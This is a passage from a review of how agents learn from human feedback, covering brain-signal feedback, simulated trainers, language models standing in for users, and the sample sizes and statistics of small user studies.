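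Poole and Lee describe a closer comparison by Luo and colleagues, based on Christiano and colleagues' method. People silently chose the better of two clips, and the program then picked one at random. An error-related potential in the person's brain signals indicated that the program had picked the clip they hadn't chosen. The decoder that detected these potentials was right 67% of the time, and for most people, agents trained this way did slightly worse than agents trained on explicit choices.

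### A robot arm trained on old recordings

The 2025 studies by the two Kim teams both trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles. The human feedback came from public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, not from people watching the arm learn. During training, the program replayed these recordings to a decoder and added the decoded feedback to the task reward.

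Kim, Shin and Lee compared three rewards, training each agent for 150,000 steps with five random seeds per person. The table gives results for the last third of training, with standard deviations for success. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path.

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward for success, with penalties for collisions | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 |
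| Task reward and decoded EEG | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Task reward and an engineered reward for following a good path | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 |

Kim, Shin and Lee call the second and third results comparable, but the spread is large, so the true difference could be substantial or close to zero. They attribute the lower path efficiency to the aim of matching people's preferences rather than finding the shortest path. The recordings cannot support this explanation, because the 12 people never saw this arm or its paths.

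A more basic problem is that Kim, Shin and Lee describe a buffer that supplied "time-aligned" segments of EEG but do not explain how the program chose a segment for each movement. If it played recorded error responses whenever the arm did something wrong, it needed a rule for what counted as wrong, and the decoded reward was a noisy version of that rule. If it played segments regardless of what the arm did, the reward contained no information about the arm's behaviour. Replaying the same segments in random order would show whether the match mattered.

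The studies also disagree about how much weight to give the decoded feedback. Kim, Shin and Lee tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found that 0.7 worked best. Kim, Shin and Jang trained for 250,000 steps and found that high weights worked less well than lower ones.

| Weight of decoded EEG | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

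They suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm too cautious. The arm had the fewest collisions on average at a weight of 0.5, but the counts varied enormously between runs. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, so even the best weight in this table is uncertain. Both reward formulas cover a range of 1, so the choice of formula does not explain why a weight of 0.7 worked in one study and 0.5 failed in the other.

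### Blood flow as feedback

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recruited 25 people at Tufts University for an fNIRS experiment and analysed data from 23. Participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the game character Flappy Bird, in conditions lasting 2 to 5 minutes. When participants only watched, the agent started each attempt well but could switch to bad actions and continue them until the attempt ended. These long stretches of good or bad behaviour suit fNIRS because its signal changes slowly.

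The decoder had to classify behaviour either as good or bad, or as good, poor or very poor. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect decoder scores 1. The last two rows below are averages over the six conditions.

| | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
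| People already in the training data | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people after personal calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The scores of 67% and 46% apply only to people whose other recordings the decoder was trained on. For new people, it did no better than guessing. Calibrating it used about 20% of a new person's data, at most about a minute per condition. Santaniello and colleagues report relative gains of 17% and 41% from calibration (the two-class averages in the table give about 13%). Even after calibration, the two-class decoder was only slightly better than chance.

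*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 21 of these participants to train a simulated robot arm. The dataset stored the robot's movements together with the person's blood flow, so here each recording belonged to the action that the agent learned from. The arm learned from these stored actions early in training and then continued by itself.

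The researchers tried adding the decoded judgment to different parts of the learning algorithm. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference, while using it to choose which stored experiences the algorithm replayed more often helped modestly. The best method used it to change the target towards which the algorithm moves its estimate of an action's value. Each of these results is an average of only five runs. Knox and Stone also found little benefit from changing the reward, but they advised against altering value estimates.

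The gains shrank when the researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs, so the decoded labels evidently mattered. But those labels originally came from comparing the robot's actions with a near-optimal policy, not from asking participants what they thought. The experiment therefore shows that fNIRS can provide some information about the robot's performance for use in training, but not that the agent learned what a particular person wanted.

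### What a live test would demand

Without the replayed recordings, a person would have to watch for a very long time. The table excludes calibration and is based on the assumption that every step in the two robot-arm studies needs its own two-second segment of EEG.

| Training run | Judgments | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, real robot | 60 | 12 minutes |
| Akinola and colleagues | 1,000 | 25 minutes |
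| Kim, Shin and Lee | 150,000 | 83 hours |
| Kim, Shin and Jang | 250,000 | 139 hours |

Before the session, someone has to fit the cap and calibrate the decoder. In the real-robot experiment, calibration took four times as long as training. Participants also have to keep fairly still. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues excluded one person whose cap had slipped. Poole and Lee add that EEG equipment needs frequent maintenance in long sessions, and that the signals drift even between trials, so a decoder may need recalibration.

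Trainers still have to pay attention, even though the response is involuntary. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one study in which the error-related potential weakened as people became bored, and another in which mental arithmetic weakened it. In the Tufts experiment, people rated watching the agent as less demanding than controlling it, but called two of the three tasks "boring" to watch. Hands-free feedback would be most useful to busy people, but their signals may be weaker because they are distracted.

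A feasible live test would collect perhaps half an hour of reactions and use a model to supply the rest, as Akinola and colleagues did. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated driving. A network learns to predict the brain's response from images of the scene, and its predictions become part of the reward, so nobody has to wear a cap throughout training. As with Robotaxi, comparing the agents with others that received reactions from other people's sessions would show whether the reactions themselves help.

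## Experiments with simulated trainers

One training run of the robot arms described above would take a person at least 83 hours, and researchers need several runs because results vary with the random seed. Many therefore replace the person with a program that gives feedback, called a simulated trainer, simulated user or oracle.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, give several reasons for using simulated trainers instead of people. Recruiting people takes time and money, and someone who trains a second agent already knows the task and may be tired or bored. A program starts afresh each time, and its designer can set exactly how often it is wrong. Bignold and colleagues tested 36 simulated trainers with 100 runs each, which would take 900 hours with human trainers if each run lasted 15 minutes.

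The drawback of simulated trainers is that whoever programs them must already know what good behaviour is. They therefore suit tasks with a known score or solution.

### Building a trainer and making it worse

In the corridor, a simulated trainer could follow a simple rule, giving +1 when the robot gets closer to the charger and −1 otherwise. It could also use the task reward, but then it could give no feedback until the last step. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the agent's behaviour with an expert agent's estimates of future reward, which exist for every step. *CueLearner* (2025) takes feedback from an agent trained to play billiards and from a route planner for a navigation task. The researchers considered human feedback impractical for experiments with many random seeds, and used it only in a final test on a real robot.

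The designer then adds imperfections. Suppose the program stays silent on half of the steps and reverses 20% of the signals it gives. Over 100 steps, the robot receives about 40 correct signals and 10 wrong ones.

Bignold and colleagues varied the amount and accuracy of feedback from 0% to 100% for a simulated car that must climb a hill. Even a little accurate feedback helped the car greatly, and further feedback added less and less. Performance fell quickly as accuracy declined, with the largest drop at 40%. This happened because the program added the trainer's +1 or −1 to the task reward, so a good action earned an average bonus of 0.6 at 80% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%, but an average penalty of 0.2 at 40%.

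Real trainers may be close to that threshold. When students advised a similar car in a study by Bignold and colleagues, evaluations were only about half as accurate as instructions, so they cannot have been right much more than half the time. Many of the students' errors probably came from late key presses, whereas the simulated trainers erred at random. Of the students' evaluations, 66% were positive. Bignold and colleagues suggest using such measurements to build more realistic simulated trainers.

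Experiments with simulated trainers also can't measure how much work the feedback would take a person. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) let simulated trainers give general rules, such as "turn right if there is an obstacle on the left". Rules helped the agent about as much as advice on single situations, with far fewer interactions. But a person, unlike a program, needs time to think of a rule and put it into words.

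### DQN-TAMER and the trainer who leaves

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) objected that earlier experiments sometimes assumed trainers who give precise, immediate feedback at every step and never stop. They simulated less ideal trainers for two small games. In Maze, the agent starts five steps from a goal on a 64-square grid. In Taxi, it has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination on a 25-square grid. The trainer gives +1 for a move that reduces the distance to the current target and −1 for any other move.

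| Imperfection | Setting |
|---|---|
| Delay | None for 30% of signals, one step for 60%, two steps for 10% |
| Gaps | A high or a low probability of feedback at each step |
| Departure | No more feedback after 30 attempts |

Their algorithm, DQN-TAMER, trains two neural networks. One estimates long-term task reward (Q), as in DQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks. The other predicts the trainer's feedback (Ĥ), as in Deep TAMER. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

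α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but the program multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. This is a deep-learning version of the action biasing that Knox and Stone had found effective.

Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs per condition, leaving out extreme results. DQN learned better when immediate feedback was added to its reward, but this advantage disappeared when the feedback was delayed. Less frequent feedback harmed every algorithm that used feedback, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the feedback ended after 30 attempts, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward and did best in both games.

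Deep TAMER's failure after the trainer left was predictable, since it has no other source of reward. The comparison between DQN-TAMER and reward shaping is more interesting, but the two methods differed in how they handled delayed signals as well as in how they used them. The shaping method credited each signal to the latest step, which was the wrong one for 70% of signals, while DQN-TAMER spread each signal over recent steps. A shaping method that also allowed for the delay might have done better.

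The test of delayed feedback was also easy. DQN-TAMER gave equal probability to delays of zero, one and two steps. These probabilities were wrong, but the true delay was always one of the three. If an agent takes two steps per second and a person needs two seconds to react, the delay is four steps, which is outside this range.

These results suggest that if feedback is late, patchy and temporary in the way Arakawa and colleagues specified, DQN-TAMER copes better than the alternatives they tried. The experiment cannot show that people give feedback in that way. For example, the simulated gaps in feedback fell at random, whereas many of Loftin and colleagues' trainers stayed silent mainly after mistakes.

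Arakawa and colleagues also had a real person train a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera system counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1, and got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. They report that the car still learned well. The demonstration had no comparison, so it does not show how much the person's expressions helped.

### B-Pref and imperfect comparisons

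Researchers can compare algorithms more easily by testing them with the same simulated trainers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of these trainers for agents that learn from pairwise comparisons. One of them, the perfect teacher, always prefers the clip with the higher total task reward. Five others each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | Departure from the perfect teacher |
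|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses at random, but favours the better clip |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls clips with similar rewards equal |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The noisy teacher chooses between two clips with the probabilities given by Pref-GUIDE's formula, where each clip's score is its total task reward multiplied by β. A higher β makes the teacher more reliable. With β = 1, it chooses a clip worth 5 over one worth 4 in 73% of cases, and a clip worth 8 over one worth 4 in 98%. It therefore errs mostly when the clips have similar rewards, while the mistaken teacher errs equally often however much the rewards differ. The short-sighted teacher discounts earlier rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as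 much as one at the end.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, with ten runs per condition. Wrong answers from the noisy and mistaken teachers often led to poor performance. Skipped questions and ties did much less harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot they worked better than perfect answers, possibly because the perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips hardly differ, which exaggerates the difference.

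This ranking of imperfections depends on their size. A teacher who reversed 1% of answers might do less harm than one who skipped most questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teachers may not exactly match any real person, and suggest combining several flaws. But the benchmark can reveal algorithms that work only with perfect feedback, and researchers still use this kind of test. For example, the main experiments in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) use the true reward to simulate human feedback, and further experiments add various irrationalities.

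One experiment with the four-legged robot allowed 2,000 questions per run. With five-second clips, a person would need about 56 hours just to watch the clips for ten runs.

### The same algorithm with programs and people

Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors. They tested their own method, R4, with both simulated and human feedback. The simulated trainer sorted clips into grades by task score, and agents trained on its ratings did only slightly better than agents trained on ratings from eight people. However, the simulated ratings differed considerably from the human ones, because they followed the task score exactly and put equally many clips in every grade. The agents may have performed similarly only because R4 works despite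 these differences, so the results don't prove that a simulated trainer behaves like a person.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compares advice from a program with advice from one person. The columns show the share of states the advice covered. The researchers set the level of uncertainty artificially for both advisers. Without advice, the agent's cumulative reward was 698.

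| Uncertainty | Program, 100% | Program, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

With no uncertainty, the person's advice on 10% of the states was almost as useful as the program's on 20%, and at higher uncertainty the person's advice was more useful. The program's results were therefore not an upper limit on what a person could achieve. But the person and the program never advised on the same share of states, and one person cannot represent human advisers in general.

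### Language models as stand-in trainers

A formula that simulates a trainer can produce a score or a choice, but a language model can also answer questions, complain or rate a conversation. Developers now use such models to train and test AI assistants. Most of the evidence on how realistically they imitate people comes from conversations, so it applies only indirectly to someone watching a robot and pressing buttons to give feedback.

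The trainer in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) is closer to the simulated teachers above. It is a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gives each of two answers a reward, then picks one at random, with probabilities set by the noisy teacher's formula. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts. A person making one comparison per prompt, at one minute each, would need over 3,300 hours to judge them all.

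Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the largest direct comparison of simulated and human users. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same role. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely objected to the assistant's errors. Their ratings were also too positive; the overall scores GPT-5.1 gave, for instance, were too high by 18% of the scale. An assistant trained on such ratings would get praise that real customers would not give. However, the people were paid to play a role, and customers with their own money at stake might differ from the models even more.

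By contrast, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, found a case where a simulated user was less helpful than real people. They trained assistants with a language model as the user, then tested them in two guessing games. In one game, the smaller assistant scored 0.61 when GPT-4o played the user and 0.78 with real people, and the larger one scored 0.56 and 0.78. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. Because language models can be more helpful than people in one task and less helpful in another, no single correction would make their feedback realistic.

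More capable models do not necessarily imitate people better. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), an automated judge rated GPT-5 barely more human-like than a much smaller model, but training the smaller model specifically to pass as human helped considerably. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) compares how simulated and real users react when an assistant challenges something they said, with mixed results. One GPT model adjusted its objections far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request, but another GPT model and two Claude models came closer. These differences matter for training because an assistant can learn little from a user whose reaction hardly depends on what the assistant does.

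Simulated trainers can also give an unrealistic amount of feedback. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users of a cooking assistant resembled 45 human participants in most respects but spoke to the assistant much more often. An assistant developed with them might rely on more feedback than people would give.

The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the results. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the same untrained assistant scored 43.9 in a guessing game when GPT-5.6 played the user and 24.4 when Claude Opus 5 did. A researcher who used only one of them could mistake a quirk of that model for a property of the assistant.

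A more direct test of simulated trainers is to train an agent with each one and have people judge the agents. *StudentSim* (2026) does this for a chess tutor. One version of the tutor learned from the reactions of a model trained to imitate students, and another from GPT-5.4 playing a student. Human experts rated the first version higher for accuracy, guidance and personalization. The experts judged only the finished tutors' answers, which takes far less time than giving feedback throughout training.

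## How studies with human trainers are designed, and what small samples allow

A human trainer, unlike a simulated one, has perhaps an hour to spare, which affects the size of a study, the choice of tasks and the strength of the conclusions.

### From a short session to a small sample

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called SDP, which reduces the number of comparisons an agent needs. Before anyone gives feedback, SDP trains the reward model to give random behaviour a low reward, so that people don't have to judge it. They tested SDP with simulated trainers on nine robot tasks, including walking on four legs and opening a drawer. They tested it with people on only two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. They chose these because agents could learn them from 40 and 48 comparisons,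 which kept the sessions short.

A session on one task still took 60 to 90 minutes and produced one training run per algorithm. Sixteen people took part, seven on the pendulum task and twelve on the cart task, with three doing both. Watching 48 pairs of two-second clips takes little more than three minutes, so much of the session presumably went on instructions, practice, replays and waiting for the agent to train between batches of questions. Faster computers might therefore allow more runs per person, even if people's attention span stays the same.

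The other option is to recruit more people. The researchers' time matters more here than the payments. Paying Zhang and colleagues' 50 participants $20 per session comes to only $1,000, but a study with 128 people who come one at a time, at four sessions a day, takes 32 working days. Li and colleagues say that earlier TAMER studies had only 50 to 100 participants because recruiting people is difficult. Many studies have far fewer.

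Coroiu and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications and found 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback. Two reviewers independently screened each record, and the team kept 20 studies that involved real people and measured effects on both the robot and the person. They classified ten of these as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. They classified another five as larger studies, but the participants in those five did not represent the robots' intended users.

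Zhang and colleagues report that most earlier studies of agents that learn from live feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers themselves. They describe their own sample of 50 as the largest among related studies, which holds only if the museum experiment, with 561 visitors, is excluded. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, 18 of which state how many people other than the authors gave feedback.

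| Research covered | Source | Participants per study |
|---|---|---|
| Robots learning from human feedback, 2020–2025 | Coroiu and colleagues | Fewer than 25 in 10 of 20 studies |
| Agents learning from live feedback | Zhang and colleagues | Mostly fewer than 10 |
| Learning from preferences, 2012–2024 | Muslimani and Taylor | 4 to 143, median 19 |

These sample sizes are not unusual for research on how people use computers. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference in the field. Experiments on trainers' behaviour tend to be larger than tests of algorithms. Ho and colleagues had 180 people in each of three experiments, whereas nine people trained the first TAMER agents. A short online task with a virtual dog is much easier to repeat with many people than a supervised session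 with a robot.

### The same people or different people

To compare two algorithms, researchers can have every trainer use both (a within-person design) or give each algorithm its own group of trainers (a between-person design). Trainers differ greatly in skill, and a within-person design removes much of this variation by comparing each trainer with themselves. If trainers' results with the two algorithms have a correlation of 0.5, reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 34 people in a within-person design, compared with 128 split between two groups.

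The drawback is that the first session affects the second. By then, the trainer knows the task and has practised timing the feedback, but may also be tired or bored. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means varying the order so that each condition comes early for some people and late for others. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), for example, researchers randomly chose which of four conditions each participant started with, and presented the others in a balanced random order.

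Counterbalancing makes a comparison fair only if practice helps equally in both orders. Suppose two algorithms, A and B, are equally good, and half of the trainers start with each. If practice adds 4 points to the second session in both orders, both averages rise by 2. But if practice with A adds 4 points to B while practice with B adds only 1 point to A, B's average rises by 2 and A's by 0.5. B then appears to be 1.5 points better, and adding participants will not correct this. Researchers can check for the problem by comparing only the first sessions, but the study then becomes a between-person design with half as many results.

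A between-person design avoids these effects but needs more people. It is better when experience with one condition would change how people behave in the other. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, someone used to regular prompts might have kept giving feedback at the same intervals after the prompts stopped.

A paper's description of its study design can be confusing. Muslimani and Taylor call their study between-subjects, but they also write that each participant gave preferences for both algorithms, which is a within-subjects comparison.

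Researchers can avoid this choice by using recorded feedback. Kharyal and colleagues collected each person's ratings once and trained both R4 and the older method on them, so each person served as their own comparison without doing the task twice. This works for ratings of existing clips, but not for live training, where each algorithm makes the agent behave differently and so receives different feedback.

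### A study limited by fatigue

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn people's preferences by asking which of two routes they liked better. The CRED method generates several preferences the person might have and plans a route for each. It also varies the surroundings, such as by replacing grass with gravel, to find the most informative pair of routes to compare. The researchers recruited 25 people on a university campus for two tasks, in which a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table and a delivery robot crossed a town.

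Every participant used CRED and two other methods, in random order, and answered six questions per task. One method showed random routes in random surroundings, and the other showed routes based on the robot's current best guess, always in the same surroundings. Tung and colleagues limited the study to these three conditions "to avoid participant fatigue".

The researchers told participants what to prefer. The coffee should not pass over electronics, and the delivery robot should avoid asphalt. This gave the researchers a correct answer to score each robot against, but it meant they tested how well robots learned an instruction rather than a person's own taste. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the correct one, where 1 is perfect.

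| Method | Coffee task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes, random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Best-guess routes, fixed surroundings | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages in the table were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, except its advantage over random routes in the coffee task. In that comparison, both methods' results included a few outliers, perhaps from people who had not followed the instructions.

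Because of the limit on conditions, the human results also cannot show how much of the difference between CRED and the best-guess method comes from how they choose routes and how much from whether they vary the surroundings. Tung and colleagues tested this in simulation. They also left a version of the best-guess method with random surroundings out of the human study, because in simulation it had done about as well as the ordinary version. But simulation was a poor guide to how well random routes would work with people. When users were simulated, random routes in the delivery task were competitive with CRED, but they did clearly worse with people, who found them hard to interpret. Simulation can reveal such confusion only if someone has programmed it into the simulated users.

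### Finding trainers and leaving some out

In a laboratory, researchers can control the screen, the instructions and interruptions, but most volunteers are students or colleagues. Researchers can recruit more people faster online, but they cannot see whether anyone is paying attention. The source of participants can also change the results. Loftin and colleagues found that volunteers mostly withheld punishment, while paid online workers mostly did not.

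The Amsterdam museum offered a wider range of ages, and its visitors were already on site. They came in groups of up to four and trained their agents for up to 15 minutes. Li and colleagues excluded 63 of the 561 visitors. Five had no parental consent, three had never played Super Mario, one lost the internet connection and one left after five minutes. The other 53 misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and pressed the keys at random, or interrupted their relatives.

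Excluding confused participants can bias a study's results because confusion, unlike missing consent, is related to how well someone trains an agent. If the instruction to use facial expressions confused more people than the ordinary instructions did, excluding the confused people would make the facial-expression condition look better than it was. Reporting the number of exclusions in each condition would let readers check for this.

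Even a numerical rule for excluding outliers leaves researchers some choice. For *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) recruited 39 people to teach an agent to drive in a racing game. One group gave only demonstrations, and the other could add spoken-style instructions such as "slow down before turns". Four people did not finish. The researchers removed a fifth person because that person's agent, with an average speed of 7.3, was more than three standard deviations below the mean of 49.3. They calculated the mean and standard deviation from the other 34 people. If they had included the fifth person, the distance would have been about 2.7 standard deviations, and the same rule would have kept the result. Removing it was still reasonable, since an agent that only steered left would have been faster. But researchers who decide on such details after seeing the data can unintentionally choose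 the version that favours their method.

*Blinding*, or hiding which algorithm is the new one, guards against another kind of bias. Trainers who know may try harder with the new algorithm, and an experimenter who knows may give more encouragement. Researchers can hide the algorithm's name from both, but not a different interface. A co-author, such as the trainer in the TurtleBot demonstration of COACH, is especially hard to blind. Kharyal and colleagues also solve this problem by using the same ratings for both methods, so participants cannot favour one.

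### What researchers measure

Researchers usually judge a method by the agent's task score or success rate. They also measure the feedback itself, but mostly its quantity. In Coroiu and colleagues' review, eight of the 20 studies counted pieces of feedback, two assessed whether the feedback was correct and one examined its timing. A method can score well on quantity by collecting many careless judgments.

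For the trainer's effort, researchers often use the NASA-TLX. People answer six questions after the task, about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful they were. A high score for success means a low workload, so researchers reverse that answer before averaging. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, success averaged 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, which becomes 8 − 4.86 = 3.14. The average of all six is then

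(2.29 + 1.57 + 1.71 + 2.29 + 1.29 + 3.14) / 6 ≈ 2.05.

The questionnaire is quick and allows comparisons within a study. For instance, CRED had a median workload of 1.83, compared with 2.67 for random routes. Comparisons between studies are less reliable because researchers use different scales. People also answer from memory at the end, so a single score can't show when the work became tiring.

### How many people a comparison needs

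Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The *power* of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Many researchers aim for 80%. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of people. For a difference of 0.8, the formula gives about 25 people per group, and for 0.5 it gives about 63. Exact calculations, which allow for the fact that the standard deviation is itself an estimate, give 26 and 64.

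Suppose agents' success rates vary between trainers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The last column shows how much two algorithms' average success rates must differ for a study to detect the difference reliably.

| People in each group | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 40 points |
| 10 | 1.3 | 27 points |
| 17 | 1.0 | 20 points |
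| 26 | 0.8 | 16 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 394 | 0.2 | 4 points |

With five trainers per group, an algorithm that raises the success rate from 50% to 70% will usually fail to show a significant advantage. Small studies can still establish very large effects, such as the difference between an agent that learns a game and one that learns nothing.

The number of people a study needs depends on what it compares, because smaller differences are harder to detect. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), a study of how people perceive robots, estimated that it would take 22 people to compare an ordinary robot with one that used both speech and body language, but 6,902 to compare speech with body language. The same probably applies to training agents, where a few people may be enough to show that feedback helps, but it may take hundreds to choose between two good ways of using it.

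Even the museum study, with 100 to 154 people in each of its four groups after exclusions, was too small to answer some of its questions. Competition between visitors had a correlation of 0.10 with the amount of feedback, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Its correlation with the agents' scores was only 0.04, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 2,450 people per group.

Some researchers calculate the sample size in advance. For *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), they took the expected effect from closely related work, calculated that they needed 27 or 28 people, and recruited 32. If the real effect is smaller than expected, a sample chosen this way may be too small. According to *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), many studies in that field were large enough to reach 80% power for a medium-sized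 effect (0.5 standard deviations), about as many were too small, and almost none were large enough to reach it for a small effect.

### Forty runs from eight people

Researchers often train several agents on each person's feedback, as Kharyal and colleagues did. These extra runs are cheap, but they can make a study look larger than it is. Suppose eight trainers each provide feedback for five runs. The trainers' true averages differ with a variance of 4, and the runs from any one trainer also vary with a variance of 4. The variance of the overall mean is

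4/8 + 4/40 = 0.6

because there are eight independent trainers but 40 independent runs. If the researchers treat all 40 runs as unrelated, they calculate

(4 + 4)/40 = 0.2.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the researchers report 0.45 when the correct value is 0.77, about 1.7 times as large. If they compare two groups of trainers this way and the algorithms are equally good, they will find a "significant" difference about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

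More runs do little to help.

| Trainers | Runs per trainer | Total runs | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.2 |

Collecting ten times as many runs from the same eight people reduces the variance only from 0.6 to 0.51, while doubling the number of people halves it. The first row resembles a check that Li and colleagues made before the museum study. The first author trained the Super Mario agent ten times, and it reached 120 points after 12 attempts, whereas a standard algorithm needed about 500. This showed that the game was suitable for 15-minute sessions, but gave little evidence of how well visitors would do.

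If the same trainers provide feedback for both algorithms, much of the difference between trainers cancels out. Some variation remains because an algorithm may suit some trainers better than others, and reducing the resulting uncertainty also requires more trainers rather than more runs.

The same problem arises wherever measurements come in clusters. Coroiu and colleagues separated data about participants from data about individual judgments so that they didn't count one person's judgments as independent evidence. The museum's visitors came in families, whose members may have trained in similar ways. If relatives' results had a correlation of 0.1 and visitors shared a condition in groups of four, the variance of the mean would be 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as large as for strangers. The 498 remaining visitors would then provide about as much information as 383 unrelated ones.

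A *multilevel model* handles this by estimating the variation between people separately from the variation within each person's results. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their 34 agents in 518 runs, on different tracks and from different starting positions, for a total of more than 17,000 results. Their model included a separate term for each participant and each track. The advantage of adding instructions was still significant in all three kinds of test, but only moderately, with corrected p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. Treating all 17,000 results as independent would have wrongly made the advantage seem nearly certain.

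### Exaggerated effects and missing ones

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Suppose one algorithm is truly better than another by 0.5 standard deviations, and many teams compare them with ten trainers per group. With groups this small, an observed difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. Fewer than one team in five will get such a result, and those that do will report an effect nearly twice the true size or larger. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated effects. A team that plans its study for an effect of 0.94 will recruit about 19 trainers per group when it needs 64.

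A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no difference. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences in SDP's performance by gender, age, education or background in computing, and call this "particularly encouraging" for use by non-experts. But in the pendulum task, agents trained by computer scientists had an average final score of 642, compared with 328 for agents trained by other people. With only seven trainers, this difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The data are consistent with SDP working equally well for everyone or half as well for people outside computing.

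*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) uses simulations to estimate how often such failures occur. In these simulations, an experiment with 25 participants clearly supported the researchers' main hypothesis on one measure only 41% of the time. With the same number of participants, the figure was 90% for another measure in a follow-up experiment with a harder task. Whether a sample is large enough can therefore depend on the outcome being measured.

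To show that two methods perform about equally well, researchers can use an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some limit. Zhu and colleagues used one on agents driving under normal conditions, whose average speeds were 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. The test ruled out a difference of more than 9 (p = 0.044). This is more informative than reporting no significant difference, but the limit is large, nearly a fifth of the average speed.

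### Getting more from few trainers

Researchers can *preregister* a study by publishing their hypothesis, sample size, main outcome and exclusion rules before collecting data. If Zhu and colleagues had done this, they would have settled in advance how to calculate their three-standard-deviation limit. Preregistration would also prevent researchers from moving the significance threshold after seeing the results. It makes a significant result easier to believe, though it doesn't increase the study's power.

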